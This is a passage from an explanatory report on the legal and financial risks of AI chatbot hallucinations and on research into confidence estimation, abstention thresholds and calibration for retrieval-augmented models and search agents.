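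Accurate confidence scores might have helped in both incidents if the lawyers had acted on them. But the immediate failure was that nobody opened the cited cases before filing. Legal research products had given faulty answers often enough in published tests that a well-known brand did not justify skipping that check.

### Why companies answer for their chatbots

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, and that it made the statement negligently. The customer must also show that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

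Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to trust one page over another, or to check each against the rest.

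The decision requires reasonable care, which is less than perfect accuracy, so companies have some room to defend themselves. A company that tested its chatbot thoroughly and withheld doubtful answers would probably have a better case than Air Canada, which did not show that it had taken such care. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced the relevant part of the contract, so the tribunal did not decide whether such terms could shift the loss to the customer. Business Law Today notes that *Moffatt* is not a court decision and that courts are free to reason differently.

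LG München I applied a stricter rule. Under German injunction law, the person responsible for a false and damaging statement must stop making it even if they were not at fault. Careful testing might have prevented the statement, but once the statement was made, it would not have protected Google from the order.

The main dispute in the Munich case was whether the statement was Google's own. German courts usually require a search engine to act only after somebody reports an obvious violation. They reason that the operator has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists and cannot check the whole web, and that the public could hardly use the internet without search engines. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, observes that the case involved an ordinary falsehood but an unusual theory of liability.

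The court treated AI Overviews differently for several reasons. The overview summarised and evaluated its sources in its own words, and it made claims that appeared in none of them. Google could check it against a known set of pages, and people could still search the web without it. The court considered requiring Google to check an overview only after a complaint, but the result would have been the same because the publisher had complained.

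The court was also concerned that the publisher would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the false claims. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, a false statement that took some investigation to disprove could remain online, and its target would have no adequate remedy. This argument could apply to any RAG system that combines harmless documents into a damaging claim.

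Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court, LG München I, found that the overview was "comprehensible in and of itself" (English translation) and gave users no reason to check it. Further explanation was available only behind a menu marked with three dots. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

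Other courts are still working out the limits of provider liability. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the Munich judgment with another German ruling that took a different approach to deciding when AI output counts as the provider's own statement. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Cai, October 2026) examines two cases from China, one from Germany and one from the United States, and concludes that courts are increasingly holding AI providers responsible for hallucinations.

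### Lawyers have a duty to check

Unlike Moffatt, a lawyer who uses a research tool has to check its answers. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, to the best of their knowledge "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule makes no exception for text from a reputable product. In *Lacey*, the Central District of California order required the law firms to pay and imposed nothing on the companies that supplied the tools.

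In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500. She had used AI to draft much or all of a brief, had not checked it, and was not forthcoming when the court asked about it. Vaquill AI notes that in several other orders, courts also criticised lawyers for how they responded after the court found the errors. The size of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to how serious the original mistake was.

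Some penalties have been much larger. UIC Law Library describes an Alabama case in which a lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's fees. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge who had already ended a case because of false AI citations ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. In Ontario, a lawyer had to pay the profession's regulator C$31,150 in costs. In Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026), an expert described this as the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

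A lawyer can also lose the right to practise. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four cases invented by AI. She was also suspended for neglecting clients and making other false statements to courts, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

Responsibility can extend to people who never used the tool. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York case in which a senior lawyer apologised for a junior colleague's AI-generated brief and said he had believed the firm had recently acquired an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw. In November 2026, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that only two faced sanctions of $3,000,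 because the third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for it anyway.

Courts have also begun to criticise lawyers who overlook the other side's fake citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's cases, according to the ABA Journal. A party now has to spend time checking its opponent's citations, and it may not recover the cost.

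### Insurance

A company that has to pay for a chatbot's mistake may not be able to recover the loss from its insurer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are all "sending businesses the bill" when chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy. Whether an insurance policy covers the loss will depend on its wording, including any exclusion for AI.

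The cases above also show that insurance might miss much of the harm. Liability insurance usually pays for claims against the policyholder, so it would not restore Lacey's access to State Farm's documents or help a patient who never discovers that a search summary was wrong. A claim the size of Moffatt's could well be smaller than the company's deductible.

To price cover for such errors, an insurer needs to estimate how often they will occur and how much each will cost. Court decisions provide some evidence about cost but almost none about frequency. An operator that recorded how often its system was wrong at each level of confidence could give an insurer much better evidence.

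## Why does a lower error rate not by itself control risk?

Halving a system's average error rate halves the expected number of wrong answers but does not identify those that remain. Without that information, the operator can only release every answer or send every question to a person. Both choices are wasteful when most of the errors come from one kind of question.

### When is an answer worth releasing?

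Suppose a wrong answer costs L, referring a question to a person costs r, and a correct answer costs nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being wrong, releasing it costs pL on average. Releasing is cheaper than referring when pL is less than r, which gives the threshold

p < r / L

This is a simple form of Chow's rule from 1970. The version in the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) also allows for a loss on correct predictions, though this is usually zero.

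Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions and gets 5% of them wrong. Each wrong answer costs 500 and each referral costs 5, so referring a question costs less than answering it when the chance of error is above 5/500, or 1%. Answering everything costs 250,000 and referring everything costs 50,000. An operator who knows only the average error rate should therefore refer every question, which leaves the system with no use.

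Now suppose that 8,000 of the questions are easy, with a 0.25% chance of error each, and 2,000 are hard, with a 24% chance. The expected number of errors is 20 + 480 = 500, so the average is still 5%. But the operator can now release the easy answers and refer the hard questions:

| Policy | Expected wrong answers released | Questions referred | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everything | 500 | 0 | 250,000 |
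| Refer everything | 0 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Answer the easy questions, refer the hard ones | 20 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

These savings depend on accurate estimates. If an overconfident system assigns a 0.5% chance of error to the hard questions, every estimate falls below the 1% threshold. The operator then releases every answer, and the cost returns to 250,000, five times the cost of ignoring the estimates and referring everything.

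The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks, where errors were most likely, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, examined how useful models' stated confidence is when errors have serious consequences. They tested ten models without retrieval on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty stated in the prompt. The models rarely abstained, and did so about as often when the penalty was 100 as when it was 0.1.

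Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding answers whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. At penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of all ten models, but every score stayed below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The threshold was right, but the models' stated confidence was too high for it to work properly.

### Selective risk against coverage

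To see the available trade-offs, an operator can rank the answers from most to least confident, release them in that order and plot the selective risk at each level of coverage. In the example, the curve stays at 0.25% until all the easy answers are out and then climbs to 5%. The table compares it with a perfect ranking, in which every correct answer comes before every wrong one, and with a random ranking:

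| Coverage | Perfect ranking | Easy answers first | Random ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 80% | 0% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 90% | 0% | 2.9% | 5% |
| 95% | 0% | 4.0% | 5% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

All three systems are equally accurate, but an operator can use them to very different extents. With the random ranking, withholding 20% of the answers does not make the rest more reliable. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses the perfect ranking as a benchmark and measures how far real systems fall short of it. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because a system cannot separate right answers from wrong ones when the available information does not distinguish them.

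Operators who cannot quantify the harm of an error can set a limit instead. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) describes two options: cap the selective risk and answer as many questions as possible, or fix a minimum coverage and minimize the risk.

A cap on selective risk can be misleading because it limits only the average error rate of the released answers. Suppose the operator in the example sets the cap at 1%, the same figure as the cost threshold. The easy answers are so reliable that the system can release about 260 hard ones with them before the average reaches 1%. Each hard answer has an expected cost of 120, compared with 5 for a referral. The total cost is about 49,900, almost as much as referring everything.

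The operator should look instead at how many errors each additional answer adds. This is the slope of the curve that plots total errors against the share of questions referred. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts, Chow showed that this slope equals the threshold under the best rule. In the example, the easy answers add 0.0025 errors each and the hard ones add 0.24, so the operator should stop answering when the easy ones run out.

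### Equal accuracy, unequal risk

Real models with the same accuracy also differ in how many wrong answers they give. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, tested 20 language models on 15,000 questions, half of which called for a refusal because, for example, they lacked necessary information or contained a false premise. Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 both correctly answered about 60.5% of the answerable questions. But Gemini gave about 11 wrong answers per 100 questions of both kinds, and MiMo gave about 20. These figures give selective risks of 27% and 39%. Gemini answered fewer questions overall, but about as many correctly.

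In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme case from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen o4-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, whereas GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

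The scores must also distinguish between answers. *Beveridge* (2026) introduces models that make decisions, such as sorting customer-support requests, and attach a probability to each one. It compares how many decisions each system could handle alone while keeping at least 95% of them correct. Beveridge-Large-C could handle 76%, and a rival called Jev could handle 59%. General-purpose language models gave their highest confidence score to between 23% and 67% of their answers. Because those answers share the same score, an operator has to release or withhold all of them together.

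### When is a ranking enough?

The overconfident system in the worked example still ranks its answers usefully. It reports a higher chance of error for the hard questions than for the easy ones, 0.5% against 0.25%, so its risk-coverage curve and its AUROC of 0.90 are the same as with accurate estimates. The operator could bring the cost back to 20,000 by lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.4%.

In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, for yes-or-no decisions, moving the threshold works as well as correcting the probabilities, as long as the true probability never falls when the reported one rises. Both methods require a sample of checked answers, because without one the operator can't know that 0.4% is a better threshold than 1%.

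The overconfident system's ECE would give little warning of the problem. It is only 0.047 because the estimates are badly wrong for just a fifth of the questions. Reporting a 5% chance of error for every answer would reduce the ECE to zero, but no adjustment to these identical scores could separate the easy questions from the hard ones.

Rabanser and Papernot found the same limitation in image classifiers. Temperature scaling, a common correction, improved calibration considerably but left the gap to a perfect ranking almost unchanged. Combining the outputs of five separately trained models narrowed the gap because it changed the order of the scores.

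A ranking is also enough when staff can check a fixed number of answers and all errors are equally serious. They start with the answers that have the lowest confidence.

When errors differ in cost, the operator needs the probability that each answer is wrong, not just a ranking by confidence. Suppose a government assistant gets one question about office opening hours, where a mistake costs 20, and another about the deadline for a benefit claim, where a mistake costs 5,000. If a referral costs 5, the operator should refer the first question when the chance of error is above 25%, and the second when it is above 0.1%. The operator should therefore release an answer about opening hours that has a 24% chance of being wrong, but refer the question about the deadline even if the chance is only 0.25%. Ranking by confidence alone would refer the question about opening hours first, because its answer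 is more likely to be wrong.

### How precisely must the costs be known?

The strongest practical objection to the threshold is that nobody knows L. The tribunal in *Moffatt* could calculate what the chatbot's mistake had cost one passenger, but bad dietary advice to a cancer patient may leave no record. The harm from a wrong answer also varies widely between questions. Kalai and colleagues, for example, compare expanding an acronym incorrectly with misstating an elevator's capacity limit.

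Lei and colleagues tried to measure this variation by showing language models four questions at a time and asking which failure would have the greatest consequences and which the least. They converted the choices into a score for the severity of an error on each question. They also had 25 people compare 1,500 of the questions in the same way. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, so the models' judgments were a reasonable guide to people's judgments but no substitute for them. Even perfect agreement would show only which errors people consider worse, not how much financial loss or harm to health those errors cause.

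A rough estimate of L is often enough. In the worked example, releasing the easy answers and referring the hard questions has the lowest expected loss for any L between about 21 and 2,000, so an operator who guessed 100 when the true value was 1,000 would make the same decisions. Real systems produce a continuous range of probabilities, so some answers will fall close to the threshold and a wrong guess will matter more. But the loss from misjudging those answers is small, because releasing them and referring them have nearly the same expected loss.

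Uncertainty about L does not justify relying on the average error rate, which itself assumes that every error matters equally. Suppose an error costs 1,000 on the hard questions and 375 on the easy ones, so that the average over all questions is still 500. Multiplying the average error rate by the average cost gives an expected loss of 250,000 for answering everything. The actual expected loss is 487,500, because most of the errors are on the hard questions, where each error costs more.

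### What do refusals cost?

Chen and colleagues treat a withheld correct answer as harmless, which amounts to setting r to zero. The threshold is then also zero, and the safest system never answers. Anyone who runs a service has to count the reviewer's time, the user's delay, and the chance that the user gives up or finds a worse answer elsewhere.

Lei and colleagues penalize unnecessary refusals. In their main setting, a correct answer earns 1 point and refusing an answerable question loses 2. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, a model should answer when it is at least 73% likely to be right. Without a refusal penalty, that threshold would rise to 91%. Their ranking of the 20 models changed little for refusal penalties between 0.5 and 4 but changed substantially at 16 and above, where models that attempted more questions moved up. The best model for a service may therefore depend on how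 many support staff it has to handle refused questions.

Referral also costs more if reviewers make mistakes. If reviewers in the worked example are wrong 5% of the time, each referral costs 5 for their time and another 25 in expected errors. The threshold rises from 1% to 6%, and answering everything, at 250,000, is now cheaper than referring everything, at 300,000. Referring only the hard questions costs 70,000, still much less than either. This assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on easy and hard questions. If they are less accurate on the hard ones, the savings shrink.

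### When do individual estimates add little?

An operator can reasonably release every answer if errors become rare enough, but an average error rate below the threshold isn't enough. Suppose a better system makes a tenth as many errors on both kinds of question. The average error rate is now 0.5%, half the threshold, and answering everything costs 25,000. But the hard questions still have a 2.4% chance of error, which is above the threshold, so referring them reduces the cost to 11,000.

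With a further tenfold improvement, the hard questions have a 0.24% chance of error. Every answer is now worth releasing, at a total cost of 2,500, so the estimates would not change any decision. They stop being useful when even the least reliable group the operator could identify has an error rate below r/L.

Uncertainty estimates also cost money, because somebody has to build the scoring method, run it and check enough answers to set the threshold. They can save at most what the operator would lose under the better of two simple policies, answering everything or referring everything. If that loss is 2,500, spending 10,000 on estimates is not worthwhile.

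This objection is convincing for a film-recommendation service, where a bad suggestion wastes little of the user's time, but much weaker for legal research. The best system in the legal tests described earlier made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 8% of its answers. At that rate, releasing everything is cheaper than checking everything only if a faulty answer costs less than 12.5 times as much as a check. A faulty answer can cost far more than that. The sanctions against Jacquelyn Lacey's lawyers came to $31,100, and finding out whether a case exists takes minutes.

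### What can an operator learn from the average?

The average error rate is still useful. If errors cost about the same on every question, an operator can use it to forecast the total loss, set aside money for claims, and decide whether to answer every question or refer them all. It is also the right basis for choosing between two systems when the operator will release every answer from the chosen system.

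However, the average error rate depends on the questions as well as the system. If the share of hard questions in the worked example rises from 20% to 40%, the average error rate rises from 5% to 9.75%, even though the system is no worse at easy or hard questions. Similarly, when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models from its test of factual knowledge, in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed.

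Outdated documents can also raise the average error rate, as in the earlier test on who held office. When that happens, last year's rate no longer describes the system, even though the questions are the same.

Uncertainty estimates for individual answers can help when the mix of questions changes, as long as they remain accurate. If the share of hard questions doubles, the operator refers 4,000 questions instead of 2,000, and the total cost rises only from 20,000 to 27,500. But *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out that scores can be well calibrated over a whole test and still be badly calibrated for particular topics within it. If those topics become more common, overall calibration gets worse.

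One of the Beveridge models had this problem with customer-support requests, which were outside its training. It gave almost 99% of its answers a confidence above 0.8, but only 88% of those answers were correct. Rabanser and Papernot found that rankings can also deteriorate. When they tested image classifiers on corrupted pictures and on cancer scans from a different hospital system, abstaining helped less as the images differed more from the training data. An operator who replaces a document collection should therefore check a fresh sample of answers before relying on the old threshold.

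## Why do confidence measures fail when documents are added?

Most confidence measures track how consistently a model answers or how much confidence it reports. Retrieved documents tend to raise both, even when the documents are irrelevant or false. A score that worked reasonably well without documents can therefore mislead once the system adds them. Researchers have shown this most clearly in small models, but some leading models of 2026 still report far too much confidence when a question requires a difficult search.

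### Four common measures

Suppose someone asks a model for the name of Manchester United's stadium, which is Old Trafford. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If "Old Trafford" is two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.72.

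Predictive entropy uses these probabilities to measure how widely the model's answers spread. The system samples several answers to the same prompt, which can differ because the model picks tokens partly at random, and then averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities:

PE = −(1/B) Σ ln P(r | x)

Here x is the prompt, r is a sampled answer and B is the number of samples. An answer with a probability of 0.72 adds 0.33 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0, so a higher result means more uncertainty. Long answers look more uncertain because their probabilities are products of more token probabilities, and many versions of the measure correct for this. Predictive entropy also treats "Old Trafford" and "It is Old Trafford" as different answers.

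Semantic entropy solves that second problem by grouping answers with the same meaning. A separate model usually does the grouping by checking whether two answers imply each other. In the simplest version, the share of samples in a group serves as its probability:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The sum runs over the groups c. If five of ten sampled answers are Old Trafford, three are Wembley and two are Anfield, the semantic entropy is 1.03. If all ten are the same stadium, the entropy is zero, even if that answer is wrong.

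Other measures need only the text of the answers, which helps when a company does not disclose its model's probabilities. One of them, EigV (short for "sum of eigenvalues"), compares every pair of answers to estimate how many different meanings they contain. For ten answers, it ranges from 1, when they all mean the same thing, to 10, when they all mean different things.

Sampling takes a lot of computation. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) reports that entropy from ten samples takes 11 runs of the model with all the passages in the prompt, and that semantic entropy adds 45 comparisons between pairs of answers. Prompting the model to state its confidence takes almost no extra computation and works with any model. But the model generates that number in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing ensures that it matches the model's accuracy.

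### Why copying looks like certainty

Without documents, a model that doesn't know a fact tends to give different answers when sampled repeatedly, and the disagreement is a useful warning. When the prompt contains a passage with an obvious candidate answer, all the samples can copy it. Their agreement then shows that the answer is easy to find in the passage, but not that it is correct. For example, if the passage is an outdated timetable, every sample can give the same wrong departure time.

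Sampling also repeats only the generation stage. The retriever searches once and every sample uses the same passages, so differences between samples cannot measure uncertainty about whether the search found the right ones.

Agreement among a model's samples can mislead even without retrieval. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) includes a test of Claude Opus 4.7 on 48 difficult science questions, with ten samples for each. On average 94% of the samples agreed, but the majority answer was right only 58% of the time. Where at least 80% of the samples agreed, 36% of the answers were wrong. These figures are imprecise because there were so few questions, but the gap between agreement and accuracy is too large to be due to chance. Retrieval adds another source of agreement, since the samples all draw on the same passage.

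Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, looked for the cause inside the models by studying induction heads, components that copy patterns from earlier in the prompt. When they disabled the five strongest induction heads on questions the model had answered correctly, entropy rose and the correct answer became less probable. Copying from the documents had therefore been lowering the entropy, as expected.

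They also found that the same heads push entropy back up by activating "entropy neurons", which flatten the model's probabilities. A correct answer taken straight from a passage can therefore still look uncertain. Because the two effects oppose each other, entropy is a weak guide to whether an answer is supported. The highest entropy of any token in an answer separated supported answers from unsupported ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.67 on web search questions and 0.54 to 0.61 on news summaries. These results come from three older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and they concern faithfulness, so a faithful answer from a false passage would have counted as good.

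### Five axioms for uncertainty

In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025), the researchers set out five axioms for how uncertainty should change when a system adds documents. Their example is the stadium question, with a passage that correctly names Old Trafford:

| Axiom | Answer without the passage | Answer with the passage | Uncertainty should |
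| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | fall |
| 2 | Wembley | Wembley | rise |
| 3 | Wembley | Old Trafford | fall |
| 4 | Old Trafford | Wembley | rise |

The fifth axiom covers irrelevant passages. If the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species* and the retriever returns the passage about Manchester United, the uncertainty should stay about the same as long as the answer doesn't change.

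Soudani and colleagues tested seven uncertainty scores on two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They used 3,000 questions from each of three factual datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. For each question they sampled ten answers, first without documents and then with passages from three different retrievers. They also tried passages they had picked by hand, some containing the correct answer and some irrelevant. The average scores on PopQA include:

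| Documents in the prompt | EigV, Mistral | EigV, Llama 2 | Semantic entropy, Mistral | Semantic entropy, Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.18 | 4.25 | 5.66 | 4.86 |
| Irrelevant | 1.08 | 2.28 | 3.73 | 4.37 |
| From keyword search (BM25) | 1.16 | 1.42 | 3.68 | 3.45 |
| Correct | 1.08 | 1.17 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

(They calculated semantic entropy from the model's own probabilities, so the values are on a different scale from the 1.03 above.)

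With Mistral, an irrelevant passage reduced disagreement exactly as much as the correct one, so an operator who looked only at EigV could not have told which kind of passage the model had received. Irrelevant passages had a smaller effect on Llama 2, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

Some of Mistral's drop may be harmless. If all ten samples replied that the passage did not contain the answer, they would also agree. Mistral's scores satisfied the fifth axiom on PopQA, so uncertainty changed little on the questions where the answer stayed the same. The drop therefore probably came from questions where the irrelevant passage had changed the answer.

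The scores usually satisfied axioms 1 and 3, where the documents supported a correct answer, but mostly failed axioms 2 and 4. When documents found by keyword search changed Llama 2's answers from right to wrong on PopQA, average EigV fell from 2.59 to 1.45. On Natural Questions, with Contriever, a retriever that searches by meaning, semantic entropy rose in only 36% of such cases and EigV in 24%.

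The scores can still be useful despite these failures. The axioms compare the same question before and after retrieval, whereas an operator compares different answers that were all produced with documents. In the PopQA test, EigV averaged 1.45 for answers that the documents had made wrong and 1.14 for answers they had made right, so it still gave some indication of which answers were wrong. But releasing every answer that scored below 2, a threshold that might be sensible without documents, would have released most of both groups. Soudani and colleagues also found that adding documents often lowered AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, except when they supplied the correct passage.

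### A correction that trusts the documents

Soudani and colleagues then used the axioms to design a correction:

corrected uncertainty = (k₄ − α) × original uncertainty

α = k₁E + k₂R₁ + k₃R₂

E measures how closely the answer with documents matches the answer without them. R₁ measures how well the passage supports the original answer, and R₂ how well it supports the new one. In the most successful version, R₁ and R₂ come from MiniCheck, a model trained to check whether a text supports a statement. After a search on 300 validation questions per dataset, Soudani and colleagues set k₁ and k₂ to 0.05, k₃ to 0.90 and k₄ to 1.20.

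Suppose the passage leads the model to change its answer from Wembley to Old Trafford, and fully supports the new answer but not the old one. Then α is 0.90, and the correction multiplies the uncertainty by 0.30. If the model instead changes from the supported answer to an unsupported one, α is 0.05 and the multiplier is 1.15. The adjustment depends almost entirely on whether the passage supports the final answer, so the correction is essentially a faithfulness check.

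It improved the ranking on every dataset. With Llama 2 and Contriever, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. But it did little for the axioms that had failed. On Natural Questions, the share of cases that satisfied axiom 4 rose from 36% to 47%, and the share that satisfied axiom 2 fell from 34% to 33%.

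The correction assumes that the documents are true and do not contradict each other about the question. Under those assumptions, a faithful answer is also correct. If a passage wrongly names Wembley and the model copies it, the correction can cut the uncertainty by 70% or more and make the mistake look safer. Outdated passages, which were common in Ouyang and colleagues' search results, would cause the same problem. An operator with a carefully maintained collection could still benefit from the correction, but the assumptions are hard to defend for open web search.

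The main finding does not depend on those assumptions, because Soudani and colleagues used reference answers to decide which cases fell under axioms 2 and 4. Uncertainty dropped on answers they had marked as wrong, whatever the passages contained.

### Stated confidence with noisy documents

Confidence that models state in words has similar problems. In the *NOVA* study, Liu and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four question sets, with three retrieved passages per question. The average ECE ranged from 0.409 for Llama 3.1 with keyword search to 0.583 for a small DeepSeek model with Contriever. These averages alone do not show that the documents caused the poor calibration, because small models are often overconfident without them.

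Liu and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They first gave the models only a passage with the correct answer, then added two passages generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The added passages were both false, both related to the question but unhelpful, or both completely irrelevant.

False passages harmed calibration the most. They raised ECE by 32% for Llama 3.1 and by 35% for a DeepSeek model of the same size, and lowered AUROC by 9% and 16%, respectively. The models chose one of two contradictory answers, and their average stated confidence was about the same as when they had seen no contradiction.

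Irrelevant passages and related but unhelpful ones both made the models more confident than the correct passage alone did. The irrelevant text also lowered AUROC by 9% and 16%, about as much as the false text did. Adding text to the prompt seems to raise stated confidence whether or not that text contains evidence. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that misleading passages also inflated the confidence of the larger GPT-4o, even when they made up only part of the retrieved text.

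Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how a model should respond:

- If the passages contradict each other, the model should answer from its parametric knowledge, with the confidence it would have had without documents.
- Irrelevant passages should not affect the answer or the confidence.
- If none of the passages helps, the model should again rely on its parametric knowledge.

To train models to follow these rules, they took questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, and built three kinds of passage sets. One kind contained a contradiction, another the right passage and some harmless noise, and the third lacked the answer. Each model then generated several responses per question. In each response, it judged every passage and the whole set before giving an answer and its confidence in that answer.

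Liu and colleagues discarded responses that misjudged the passages or did not apply the rules. From the rest they chose those with the best-matched confidence, close to 100% for a right answer and close to 0% for a wrong one. This left about 2,000 examples, which they used to fine-tune the model that had produced them. With passages from Contriever, which the models had not seen in training, the averages over the four question sets changed as follows:

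| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.472 | 0.193 | 0.616 | 0.812 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.517 | 0.306 | 0.615 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.684 | 0.685 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.548 | 0.415 | 0.609 | 0.640 |

ECE fell by 39% on average, a large gain for so little training data. But only Llama 3.1 got below 0.25, and earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues considers any ECE above that level unsatisfactory. All four models got below 0.25 in another test, which used five constructed passages per question and two of the question sets. After training, average accuracy was unchanged or better for three of the four models.

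Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, achieved about half of the ECE reduction on the constructed passages, but it lowered AUROC for three of the four models. The prompt mostly made these models less confident overall, which improves calibration but not ranking. Another simple method has the model judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of the word "True" as the score. This did even worse. For Llama 3.1 it gave an AUROC of 0.434, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

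### Should a model fall back on its memory?

The rule about contradictory passages makes sense for well-known facts that do not change. If one passage gives Manchester United's home ground as Old Trafford and another gives it as Wembley, a model that learned the right answer in training should keep it. The rule also helps protect against false text planted on the web.

For facts that change, the rule can defeat the purpose of retrieval. Suppose a model finished training in early 2026 and a user asks that December who the president of Peru is. The retriever returns a recent page naming Keiko Fujimori and an older page naming a predecessor. Because the pages conflict, a model following the rule ignores both and answers from memory, so it can only name someone who held office before its training ended.

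The user may get no warning from the stated confidence either. Under the rule, it should equal the model's confidence without any documents, which could be very high for a fact that appeared often in the training data but has since changed.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) uses 288 questions whose answers changed after the tested models were trained, so that the models could not answer from memory. With web search, GPT-5 answered 71% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 66% correctly. A model that went back to its memory whenever two search results disagreed would lose some of those correct answers.

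The tests in *NOVA* could hardly have revealed this weakness. In the constructed conflicts, the correct passage matched a fixed reference answer and the contradicting passage was always false. The questions also came from well-known public datasets, so the models may have learned many of the answers in training. Under these conditions, a model can fall back on its memory fairly safely.

Liu and colleagues explain that the rule is meant to prevent overconfidence when the evidence is unreliable, and that it may lower confidence without correcting the answer. That aim is sound, but the model doesn't have to discard the passages to achieve it. A better rule would have the model look for a reason to prefer one passage, such as a later date or an official source, and lower its confidence if it finds none. Dates won't always settle the matter, since the small models that Ouyang and colleagues tested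 sometimes chose the older passage even when told to prefer the newer one.

### Confidence after a long search

Search agents are models that decide what to search for, read the results and search again, sometimes dozens of times, before they answer. Many researchers test them on BrowseComp, a 2025 set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. Agents state their confidence in each answer. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents had higher calibration errors than models without tools on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. On the Chinese version, *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), five commercial AI search products answered 8% to 26% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors of 39% to 65%.

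Question difficulty explains part of this, so Xuan and colleagues controlled for it. They tested a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, without tools, with tools, and after training it to use the tools, and looked only at questions it got wrong in all three cases. On Natural Questions, the model's average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% without tools to 95% after it was trained to search. In competition mathematics, where the tool ran code, it fell from 97% to 87%.

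Their explanation is that code often fails with an error message, whereas a web search nearly always returns something. The results share words with the question, and the model gets no signal when they don't answer it. This explanation is plausible and fits the effect of irrelevant passages in *NOVA*, but the experiment did not test it directly, and it used different kinds of questions for search and code.

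Xuan and colleagues then trained agents with a reward for good calibration as well as for correct answers. This reduced the small model's ECE on Natural Questions from 0.528 to 0.303 and slightly raised its accuracy. A different reward brought ECE down to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. That reward scored right and wrong answers equally when the model reported zero confidence, so it gave the model too little incentive to answer correctly. A system that is usually wrong can easily reach a low ECE by reporting low confidence.

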